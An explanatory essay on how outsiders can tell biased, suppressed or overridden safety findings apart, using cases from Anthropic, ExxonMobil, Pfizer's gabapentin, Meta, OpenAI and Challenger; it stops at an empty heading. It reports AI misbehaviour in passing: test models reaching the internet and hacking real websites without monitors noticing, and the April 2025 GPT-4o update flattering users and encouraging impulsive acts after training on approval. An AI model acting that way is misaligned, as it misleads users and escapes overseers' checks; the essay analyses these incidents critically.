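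Public claims can be more alarming than the technical report. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes a warning in the company's prospectus that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Anthropic's August risk report had rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, but it covered models that existed in July, while the prospectus covered anything the company might go on to build. Companies also have a legal reason to list every danger in a prospectus, since investors can sue over omissions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) nevertheless thought that Anthropic had played the danger down quite a lot and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Whether readers find a statement reassuring depends partly on how much danger they already expect.

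The gap at ExxonMobil, the oil company that Bak-Coleman and colleagues used as an example, was far larger, and researchers have measured it. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, a 2023 paper in *Science*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes gathered the available warming projections that company scientists had recorded between 1977 and 2003 and compared them with the warming that followed. They also gave the projections a skill score, which measures how much better a forecast did than a forecast of no change. In its simplest form:

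skill = 1 − |projected trend − observed trend| / |observed trend|

If the world warms by 0.20 °C per decade, a projection of 0.15 °C scores 75%, and one of 0.20 °C scores 100%.

Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average they predicted 0.20 °C of warming per decade, with a skill score of around 70%, and were about as good as the projections that academic and government scientists made in the same era. In public, the company emphasised doubt. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections in 1999 as based on unproven models or speculation.

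If the company's interests had distorted its climate research, its forecasts would probably have been less accurate. Their accuracy is therefore strong evidence against a biased finding, and it makes suppression or an override much more likely. It is less help in telling suppression from an override, because it doesn't show which executives read the forecasts or what they said when they decided to go on as before.

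ExxonMobil rejects the accusation that it knew the truth and hid it. Its scientists published some of their work in journals, so not all of it was secret, and some of the projections they reported came from outside models. The skill scores also use decades of temperature data that no manager had in 1980, when it was harder to know which forecast to believe. These objections weaken the charge of secrecy more than they weaken the contrast with Raymond's statement, which came after two decades of internal work that pointed to the opposite conclusion.

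ExxonMobil is an imperfect precedent for AI companies. Anyone can check a temperature forecast against measured temperatures, whereas METR's figure for Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions. Raymond also contradicted the forecasts of ExxonMobil's own scientists, while Anthropic's public sentence agreed with its private central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold.

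### When the results don't support the conclusion

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 article by Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued from their test results to the claim that a model was safe. Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the companies usually failed to explain why their results, which often showed strong abilities, meant a model was not too dangerous. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, matched or beat human experts on several biology tests. OpenAI placed it just short of the threshold for helping novices make biological weapons, but did not say what result would have put it over.

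The authors might have left out an explanation because they started from the conclusion, but they might also have been short of time or reluctant to publish details of tests about weapons. The evidence for bias would be much stronger if a company had named a failing score in advance, got that score and then found a reason to pass the model anyway. Outsiders can't check for this when a company never names a failing score.

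Anthropic's risk reports, which began in February 2026, at least set out an argument that critics can follow. METR (2026) accepted the February report's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. A conclusion can be right even if it is poorly supported, so such a gap is a better sign of how good the reasoning is than of how dangerous the product is.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complained that Anthropic's August report several times conceded versions of an objection but left its conclusion unchanged. One of Anthropic's arguments was that it monitors its models and would notice if they were badly misaligned. Mowshowitz replied that models in one of Anthropic's tests had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and that there were three incidents of hacking real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

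On another question, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Someone slanting the report to reassure readers would have kept the lower rating, because the arguments for it were already written.

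A conclusion can also change meaning when a company rewrites the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who want to cause harm. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August the company reported that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Anyone who reads "below the threshold" in two successive reports has to check that both use the same threshold.

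A narrower threshold may describe the danger better. Mowshowitz thought it reasonable to treat models substituting for human expertise as the main scenario, but he worried about ignoring the others and thought companies should need much stronger reasons to loosen a rule when a model is about to cross it. The timing of a revision is useful evidence for outsiders, because a company that has learned something might revise a threshold at any time, while one that wants to avoid the consequences will tend to do so when a model comes close.

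### Reports that embarrass the company

The August report also contained a damaging admission about the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not work on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker the filters were meant to stop.

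The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody reviewing the usual records would have seen a problem. When Anthropic found out, it had one of its models search every message people had sent in the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 from the tests. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

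The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report, in which it did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". The original rating erred in the company's favour, as a biased one would have, but a setting that hides its own effects is a good explanation for an honest mistake. Unless a document shows that someone knew in February, there was no warning for the leadership to override.

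Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose, presuming that it was not silently omitting the worst. The disclosure itself is modest evidence for that presumption, and so a reason to trust the rest of the report somewhat more. Suppose a company that is candid about everything would publish a fault like this 80% of the time, and a company that hides its worst problems would do so 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which would move someone from even odds to a 67% probability that the company is candid throughout.

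The 40% figure is invented, but even a secretive company would have had reasons to publish this fault. Anthropic had already repaired it and found no serious misuse. Tens of thousands of people outside the company had used the unfiltered models, and any of them might have spoken about it. In a second incident on the same platforms, contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. A fault that only five employees knew about and the company did not know how to fix would test its candour much better.

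Anthropic inferred from the filter failure that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist without its knowledge. Any disclosure is limited in this way, since even an honest company can publish only the faults it has found.

The report also contained a 24-minute review by Claude, which had access to internal documents, code and message channels. Claude found the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but noted its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record supported, because a method for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and some tests had leaked into the training data. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not rewrite the passages they concerned.

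Claude's remaining criticism was that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that Claude judged to be among the most informative about whether the models are aligned. Claude argued that the company could have described it in abstract terms. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the risk reports, but it had not done so when this report was published.

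## What can leaked or court-released documents show?

Readers of a redacted report have to trust the company's account of what it removed. Leaks and lawsuits can reveal a company's internal documents, often written before anyone knew how a study or a launch would turn out. Outsiders rarely get evidence closer to the decision than this, but a plan, a draft and a memo prove quite different things.

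### Plans, drafts, messages and memos

A study plan shows what researchers meant to measure before they saw any results. Suppose the invented company's plan called for 500 long conversations and its report covers only 100. Someone evidently changed the test, and the date of the change helps show why. A change made before testing began may have been meant to save money, but one made after the team had seen many dangerous answers in the long conversations is strong evidence of bias.

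Drafts show how the wording changed and sometimes who changed it. If the first draft opens with the 9% figure and the published version opens with the 1.8% figure, the edits may show whether a researcher found an error or a product manager asked for a better opening. They can also show that an executive rewrote the researchers' frank summary and so must have read their warning.

A message that stops a study, or steers it towards another question, points to suppression. The stated reason needs checking against what the company did next. People who stop a study because its method is bad often want a better one, so it is a bad sign if nobody proposed one.

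A memo to the chief executive proves that somebody wrote a warning, but not that the chief executive read it. An assistant may have held it back, or it may have sat unopened. To establish an override, an outsider also needs a reply or meeting minutes that give the reason for going ahead. A reply of "Understood, but we can't launch after our competitors" would show an override, while "Understood, so we've capped conversations at an hour" might show that the company addressed the finding.

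### Gabapentin

The case of gabapentin, a drug sold as Neurontin, shows how documents can prove bias. American regulators approved it for epilepsy in 1993, but its makers, Parke-Davis and later Pfizer, also wanted doctors to prescribe it for migraine, bipolar disorder and several kinds of pain. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for such "off-label" uses, but companies generally may not market it for them. The Pharma Letter's *Pfizer disputes NEJM findings of skewing data on Neurontin* reports that Pfizer paid $430 million in 2004 over off-label promotion. Consumers and health insurers then sued for fraud, and their case made many internal documents public in 2008.

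Vedula, Goldman and colleagues (2012), in *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*, examined more than 20,000 pages of court-released documents about a drug company. Before running trials, the company had compared the profits from seeking approval for each new use with the profits from running trials only to publish them and so encourage prescriptions. A 1996 assessment for migraine recommended the publication strategy, because approval would come too close to the end of the patent. It also recommended publishing the results "if positive". That condition is nearly conclusive evidence of bias, since it made publication depend on the results before anyone had them.

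Vedula's group compared the company's trial plans with the papers that doctors read. A trial's plan normally names a primary outcome, the measure that will decide whether the drug worked, so that researchers can't measure many things and pick a flattering one afterwards. If a useless drug is tested on ten unrelated measures at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

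The group's first comparison covered 12 published trials. NEJM Clinician reports that in eight of them, the primary outcomes in the paper differed from the planned ones. The plans for the 12 trials named 21 primary outcomes, but the papers omitted six of these and reported four only as secondary outcomes. The papers named 28 primary outcomes, 12 of them new. When a trial found no significant benefit on its planned primary outcome, the company either didn't report the trial in full or reported it with a different primary outcome. Careless authors would also change outcomes, but not so consistently in the drug's favor.

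Vedula and colleagues identified 21 trials, eight of which were never published, including all six on pain from injured tissue. They found spin in eight of the 12 published trials they could check. Some papers explained away disappointing results at length, and one paper's conclusions didn't match the company's internal report. In another case, staff openly discussed in emails how to spin the findings.

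One trial, Study 945-224, shows how the process worked. An internal report recorded its negative findings in February 2000, but the company didn't submit a paper about it to a journal until March 2002. Meanwhile, a medical writing firm drafted a review article for Pfizer, with a list of "key messages" that praised gabapentin's safety record. The review pooled the negative trial with four others and concluded that the drug helped with nerve pain. It was published in January 2003 without mentioning the writing firm. By then, reviewers at two journals had criticised the paper on the trial itself, partly because they suspected company bias.

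*Differences in Reporting of Analyses in Internal Company Documents* (Vedula, Li and Dickersin, 2013) found that even the number of patients assigned to treatment differed between the internal report and the publication in three of ten trials. For one trial, the internal report listed 42 patients and the journal article 25. The largest gap, 87 patients against 45, has an innocent explanation, because the only publication was a conference abstract with preliminary results. The paper also notes that journals' space limits may explain some missing details, and that publications from trials with nonprofit funding depart from their plans in similar ways.

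Pfizer denied misleading anyone. According to ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*, it objected that the first comparison grew out of a report written for litigation. The comparison did grow out of an expert report that Kay Dickersin, the senior researcher, had written for the plaintiffs' lawyers, and some of the 2012 paper's authors worked at a law firm. Investigators from one of the trials also answered the criticism in Gordh, Jensen and Kalso's *Reporting of Trials of Gabapentin* (2010). These are good reasons to check the work, and other people can do so because many of the documents are in a public archive. The researchers also applied the same comparison to every trial for which they had the papers, so the result doesn't depend on a few quotations chosen by a lawyer.

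Most of this evidence concerns whether the drug worked, not whether it was safe, but the method would suit a safety test just as well. The documents also suggest that the distortion happened after the research was finished, through biased reporting of some trials and suppression of others. The company's internal reports included the disappointing results, so its managers could know more than doctors who read the journals. Someone who had only the journal articles might have blamed poor research instead.

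The delay cost money. Therapeutics Initiative's *Gabapentin for pain* (2009) put spending on the drug in British Columbia at more than $30 million that year, 63% of it public money, and consumption was still rising. Such records can also come from drug regulators, which hold full trial reports and sometimes release them. *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, a review of how researchers use those reports, cites a comparison which found that published data had overstated the benefit of the antidepressant reboxetine over a placebo by up to 115%.

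### Project Mercury

Meta's Project Mercury is a less settled case, because the public has seen the plaintiffs' account of the documents but not the project's full plans and results. American school districts are suing Meta and other social media companies over harm to young people. In November 2025 their lawyers filed a brief that quoted Meta's internal documents. According to the trade outlet Carrier Management, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 to find out what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025) dates the start of the project to 2019 and says it also covered political polarisation, news and daily social life.

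According to the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (measuring oneself against others). Meta then called off further work and didn't publish the result. Internally, it said the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. A staff researcher disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison" and adding an unhappy face.

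Another employee compared the situation to tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet. Carrier Management describes this as a worry about hiding negative findings. In the longer quotation in Legal Reader, which begins "If the results", the employee asks how it would look if the results were bad, Meta didn't publish them and they leaked. The employee could have written that before the results came in. In that case, the message would show that staff had thought about withholding a bad result, but not that they had one. The date of the message would help to show which came first, but news reports don't give it.

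A second discrepancy affects the diagnosis even more. KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege* reports that staff assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. An otherwise very similar story in Carrier Management, apparently a later version, says only that a staffer privately insisted they were. If Clegg received that assurance, a senior executive knew of the finding and there may have been an override. If one researcher said it to a colleague, that message alone doesn't show that any decision-maker heard it.

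The filing also accuses Meta of misleading Congress by saying it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. That statement is hard to defend as a full account of what the company knew. It could still be literally true, because a one-week study of Facebook users can measure the effect on teenage girls only if it includes enough of them to analyse separately.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, says that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. People in such a study know that they have quit Facebook, and many have read that it is bad for them. They may feel better, or say that they do, because they expect to. Stone says that Meta designed the project in stages to avoid this problem, and ended it when a pilot showed that the design didn't work. On this account, the complaint about the "media narrative" was a clumsy description of a real problem with the method.

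The result itself looks ordinary next to published trials. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Deactivation improved users' well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. A much larger trial around the 2020 election, which Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues published in 2025, compared deactivating for six weeks with deactivating for one. The longer break improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users.

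News reports of the Mercury filing give no effect size, so we can compare only the direction of the effect, which is the same in all three studies. That is a reason to doubt that the Mercury result was a fluke, but it doesn't resolve Stone's objection, because people in the published trials also knew whether they had left the platform, and this could have biased all three studies in the same way. Stone described Mercury as confirming the public research, but thought that none of it showed the actual effect of using the platform.

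The second Allcott trial also complicates the accusation against Meta, because Meta ran that research programme jointly with academics, and a company determined to hide every result of this kind wouldn't have done so. But Meta had less control over a project with outside partners, so the trial is a weaker test of what the company does with results that only its own staff have seen.

Mercury fits suppression best. Meta agrees that it stopped the study, and if the plaintiffs are right that it never disclosed the result, the finding was suppressed whatever the motive. It is much less clear whether the motive was honest. Expectation effects are a real problem, and companies seldom publish failed pilots. But Meta could have published the result with a warning about its weakness, as academics did with theirs. Stone's account would be more credible if a plan written before the pilot specified how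 large an expectation effect would end the project. Evidence that Meta had accepted a similar study with the same weakness and a flattering result would count heavily against him.

Other documents in the same filing look more like evidence of overrides. According to Carrier Management, the plaintiffs say Meta knew that maximising teenagers' engagement exposed them to more harmful content, and did it anyway. They also say Meta delayed measures against child predators for years because of concerns about growth, and pressed safety staff to circulate arguments for not acting. If that last claim is true, an override led to biased research, because staff had to justify a decision somebody else had already made. Meta disputes the allegations and says its safety work is broadly effective.

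Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports that a former Meta data scientist told jurors the company had rejected a proposal to switch on Instagram's break reminder by default because of its effect on core business metrics. That reason doesn't address the finding that hardly any teenagers were using the reminder. Minutes of the decision would be better evidence than a former employee's memory, and they might record other reasons.

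### What the courts have decided about Meta

The legal outcomes since then have been expensive for Meta but provide little evidence about Mercury. Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reports that in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a teenager's mental health and awarded $6 million. That verdict concerned harm to one person, and a product can cause harm whether or not anyone buried a study about it.

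A group of states took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland in August 2026. They accused the company of hiding what it knew and expected to question its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, before the jury, so the trial might have revealed more. It ended in its second week with a settlement. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a deal with 47 states that also requires daily time limits for children and stronger age checks. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial is risky and embarrassing even if it expects to win, so the payment is weak evidence about any particular study.

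In October a New Mexico judge found that Meta had intentionally deceived users and ordered it to pay $25 billion. Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, reports that the case was about control of personal data, following the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Meta plans to appeal. The ruling may lower trust in the company's public statements, but it doesn't show why Meta stopped an experiment on well-being.

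### Private memos about OpenAI

The best-known leaked documents about an AI company are mostly about one person, Sam Altman. In the autumn of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent secret memos to three other board members while they were discussing whether Altman was fit to run the company. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a *New Yorker* investigation, is based on those memos and on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who once led safety work at OpenAI and now runs its rival Anthropic.

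According to Tech Brew's summary of the article, one memo begins with a list of Altman's supposed habits, the first of which is "Lying". The conclusion in Amodei's notes is that the problem with OpenAI "is Sam himself". If the documents are authentic, they prove that two senior people held these opinions, and that board members received Sutskever's memos before they removed Altman that November. They don't prove that Altman lied, which would require details of the incidents behind the list and some independent record of them.

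Both men had an interest in the matter. Sutskever was writing for colleagues who were deciding whether to dismiss Altman, so the memos probably left out much that was in Altman's favour. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) points out that both men later founded their own AI companies. That rivalry can't have shaped what Amodei wrote before leaving OpenAI, though an existing quarrel could have. The rivalry is a better reason to ask who released the notes in 2026 and which pages they chose.

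Some claims in the article are easier to check than a judgement of character. Amodei had wanted OpenAI to promise to stop competing with any rival that came closer to building advanced AI safely, and to start helping it. According to the notes, as Microsoft's 2019 investment was closing, he discovered that Microsoft could veto such a merger. The contract would confirm or refute this. OpenAI also pledged in 2023 to give a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. The article puts the actual share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, and internal allocation records could show whether that is correct.

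Even if the computing figure is right, it doesn't establish that managers overrode a finding. A team with a tenth or less of the promised resources may never produce a finding for managers to ignore. If OpenAI held the resources back because it feared the results, it biased the research through the choice of what to study. If it wanted the chips for products, it broke a commitment and left a gap in its knowledge. The documents described so far fit the second explanation at least as well as the first.

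Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", and that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent" ones. When the reporters asked to interview researchers working on existential safety (preventing human extinction or permanent loss of control), a company representative replied that this was not "like, a thing". These answers are some evidence of OpenAI's priorities in 2026, but they don't show what Altman knew or decided in 2019 or 2023.

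An outside investigation into the allegations that led to Altman's removal might have helped, but it produced no written report. Outsiders have the accusers' papers but no comparable record of how anyone tested their claims. The missing report is some reason for suspicion, since a company that was fully cleared would usually want that in writing. The suspicion shouldn't be strong, though, because lawyers also advise clients to avoid written reports for fear of future lawsuits.

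### Who chooses the documents

Leakers can release only what their jobs let them see. A researcher will usually have the study plan, the drafts and the team's messages, but not the minutes of an executive meeting. Leaks from research staff therefore tend to show that somebody raised a concern, but not what the decision-makers did about it. Leaks from board members can show that, though board members may know little about how the tests worked.

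A lawsuit can uncover more, because American courts can make a company hand over documents from both the laboratory and the boardroom during the stage called discovery. The plaintiffs' lawyers then pick the ones that help them. Law360's *How A Cigar Box And An Expert On Lying Cost Meta $25B* reports that the lawyers who won the New Mexico case recommend working out a trial's themes during discovery. This is sensible advice for winning a case, but it means that lawyers may be looking for documents to fit a story while they are still learning what happened.

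Legal strategy also affects which kind of failure comes to light. Plaintiffs have a stronger claim if they can prove that executives knew of a danger, so their lawyers will look hard for ignored warnings and hidden results. A biased study can help the defence, because executives who read a falsely reassuring report can say that they didn't know. In a fraud case, though, biased research can help the plaintiffs. The gabapentin plaintiffs had a strong reason to expose it, since misleading publications were part of the fraud they alleged.

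The defendant also influences which documents the public sees. Stone complained of "cherry-picked quotes" in the Mercury filing, yet Meta asked the court to strike the documents behind them. He said that Meta objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal. A company can have good reasons to object, such as the privacy of employees and users. But a company that says it was quoted out of context could support that claim by releasing the context. If it refuses to release even the surrounding messages, outsiders should be a little less willing to accept the claim.

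Publicity may also change what companies write down. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* describes a senior Meta analyst who told jurors in Tennessee that the company shouldn't release its user research. After a famous leak, the analyst feared that people would misinterpret the research. That fear could be an honest reason to keep a study private, or it could equally be an excuse. If managers respond to it by commissioning fewer studies, later investigators will find less evidence of biased or overridden findings.

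State attorneys general are now also suing OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT. Those cases could release records that the *New Yorker* documents lack, including test plans, successive drafts of system cards and minutes of launch decisions. The files on GPT-4o would be especially useful, because critics say OpenAI rushed its launches. To tell biased findings from overridden ones, the states would need to ask for complete sets of tests, like those the gabapentin researchers had, and for the replies to any warnings. OpenAI could withhold confidential legal advice, and a settlement could keep much of the rest private. The states that sued Meta in 2023 waited until August 2026 for a trial, which ended before Zuckerberg testified.

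## When does a launch after a warning count as an override?

The states suing OpenAI may eventually find a warning that somebody wrote before a launch. That alone wouldn't prove an override, because companies often launch after warnings and are sometimes right to. An outsider has to show four things:

- Somebody gave a specific warning before the decision.
- The warning reached the people who decided.
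- The warning was sound on the evidence available at the time.
- The reasons for going ahead did not answer it.

At the invented company, the warning that "9% of answers in long conversations could seriously hurt someone" is specific. A chief executive could hardly answer a vague one like "I have a bad feeling about this launch." If the 9% figure never reached the chief executive, somebody may have suppressed it. If the figure came from a faulty test, setting it aside was not an override, even if the chatbot later hurt people for some other reason.

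### How hindsight distorts the judgement

People tend to overrate a warning once they know that the launch after it ended badly. Suppose a safety team warns before each of ten launches that there is a one-in-ten chance of serious harm, and has the odds right. On average, one of the ten launches will cause serious harm. The warning before that launch will look prophetic and the other nine will look like false alarms, but all ten were equally sound. A journalist who investigates the disaster will probably read only the warning that came before it.

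An override can also go unnoticed because of luck. If the chief executive ignores the 9% because a rival is launching that week, and by chance nobody gets hurt, the decision was just as bad as if someone had been hurt.

One way to limit hindsight bias is to use only documents written before the launch and ask whether the warning would still seem sound if the launch had gone well. It also helps to check whether the same team gave the same warning before launches that did go well.

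### The Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the next morning's launch of Challenger. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between the booster segments. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time, and the engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly.

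On the coldest earlier launch, the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), according to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Hot gas got past some of the seals on that flight and left grease that Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, described as black as coal. So Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

George Hardy, a manager at the NASA centre that oversaw the boosters, said he was appalled by the recommendation but said he would not launch against it. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately but took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". The managers reversed the recommendation. Challenger took off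 the next morning at 36°F (2°C) and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

The warning was specific, since it named a temperature. It reached Thiokol's managers and the NASA managers on the call but went no higher. Stanley Reinartz, who ran the shuttle project at Hardy's centre, testified that he had decided not to pass it further up. The commission concluded that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the recommendation, and would very probably not have launched if they had. Thiokol's managers therefore overrode the finding, under pressure from NASA's managers. NASA's top officials could not override it, because their subordinates had withheld it from them.

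It is harder to judge whether the warning was sound without being influenced by the explosion. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that much more had got past on the colder flight, but a comparison of two flights is weak evidence and would not have supported a prediction that Challenger would explode. The recommendation against launching didn't depend on such a prediction. It would have been good advice even if the crew had come home, because nobody had flown with seals colder than 53°F, so nobody knew how they would behave close to freezing.

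The managers did have technical reasons for going ahead. Mason recalled tests in which an O-ring still sealed after engineers had cut away an eighth of an inch of it. That partly addressed the worry about damage to the rubber, but Boisjoly was mainly worried that the first ring would be slow to seal, and that by then the backup ring might no longer work. Lund testified that Thiokol usually had to prove it was ready to fly, but that evening its staff felt they had to prove they were not ready, and they couldn't. The lack of proof that the seals would fail did not address the warning that nobody had tried them in such cold.

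### Vaughan's account

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch because she expected to find misconduct. The original documents changed her mind, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedures. Its engineers could inspect the O-rings only after a flight, so they would find damage, work out a cause, fix it and fly again. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, and concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than wrongdoing.

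The shuttle's 24 earlier safe flights are weak evidence that a fault was harmless. If a fault destroys one flight in 25, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. The evidence is even weaker if few of those flights took place in the cold.

Vaughan told Retro Report that the people involved "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk", and some of the testimony to the commission supports her. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions, and one of the charts he used that night gave the reasons. After a flight in 1985 damaged a backup ring, NASA formally restricted later launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived the restriction for six flights in a row.

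According to another chapter of the Presidential Commission's report, NASA had played down the joint problems in briefings to management, and her account explains this less well. The last evening wasn't routine either, because everybody on the call knew that the engineers responsible for the seals had advised against launching, and that this was unusual. A culture that had grown used to damaged O-rings may explain why managers found the warning unconvincing, but their reasons still didn't answer it.

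If Vaughan is right, judgement and decision both failed. The pressure to keep flying had distorted the standard for judging the seals, so a manager could apply it honestly and still set aside a sound warning. An AI company could drift in the same way. Suppose it launches a chatbot with a 2% rate of dangerous answers and nothing terrible happens, so it accepts 3% for the next model and 5% for the one after. By the time the team reports 9%, the increase may look modest. An outsider should compare the new rate with the original limit as well as with the previous model's rate.

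### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

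OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between the favourable measurements and the testers' impressions. It launched the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

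Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the testers. On that reading, the launch was something like an override, because the people who decided knew about the unease and went ahead anyway.

The warning was vague. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company's remark that, "looking back", they were hinting at something important is hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt the same about earlier updates that turned out fine. If they had similar concerns about most of those updates, the managers had little reason to stop this one.

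A better explanation is that the formal tests measured the wrong thing. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, so OpenAI trained the model partly to win approval and then ran a trial that measured approval. Both a flattering model and a more helpful one would do well in such a trial. If each had an 80% chance of a good result, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and OpenAI could not use a good result to tell which one it had built.

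The trial therefore couldn't answer the testers' concern, although the managers may honestly have thought it did. Whether the favourable finding was also biased depends on why nobody had tested for sycophancy. A company profits from a chatbot that people like, so it has an interest in treating approval as a sign of quality. But an honest team could also have failed to distinguish the two. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and was researching emotional reliance but had not yet added that work to its launch tests. This makes the missing sycophancy test harder to excuse, but it isn't evidence that anyone left it out to get a better result.

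All of this comes from OpenAI's own account. The company didn't have to reveal that testers were uneasy, which is a reason to believe the account, but it also chose the words "slightly off", which may understate their concerns. The testers' original notes would be better evidence. If a tester wrote that the model agreed with everything, including a user's plan to stop taking medication, the case would look much more like an override.

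### The original GPT-4o launch

The first release of GPT-4o, in May 2024, raises a different question. In a *Washington Post* report carried by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said some safety staff felt pressured to rush their tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The tests for catastrophic risks took one week. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that nine days were allowed for safety testing.

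Nobody in the *Post* report describes an alarming result. Staff had expected the model to pass, and they complained about how OpenAI was testing it. So there is no known finding about the model's dangers that the leaders could have overridden. At most, they overrode a warning that the tests needed more time.

But a deadline can bias the research. Suppose testers can read 400 conversations a day and a dangerous behaviour appears in one conversation in 2,000. In a five-day week they read 2,000 conversations and have a 37% chance of missing the behaviour. In four weeks they read 8,000, and the chance falls to about 2%. A short schedule also favours tests that run quickly, so the team may drop the ones that follow a user for days. Honest researchers can therefore produce a reassuring report because somebody else chose a launch date that left too little time for testing.

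This bias makes an override less likely to be discovered, because it may leave no warning to override. A manager who gives the team one week instead of four may never see a bad result that they might otherwise have had to ignore.

OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch was stressful. A member of the testing team said that a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been squeezed and that the company should not do it that way again. The team had done practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

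The same team member described a fallback plan, agreed with the company's leaders in April. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This is fairly good evidence against an intention to launch regardless of the results, because it made a bad result much easier to act on. It also weakens the most quoted detail in the story, that OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began, because the party could go ahead with the earlier version whatever the tests showed. The plan doesn't show that one week was long enough to find a rare danger, though.

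### Findings that changed decisions

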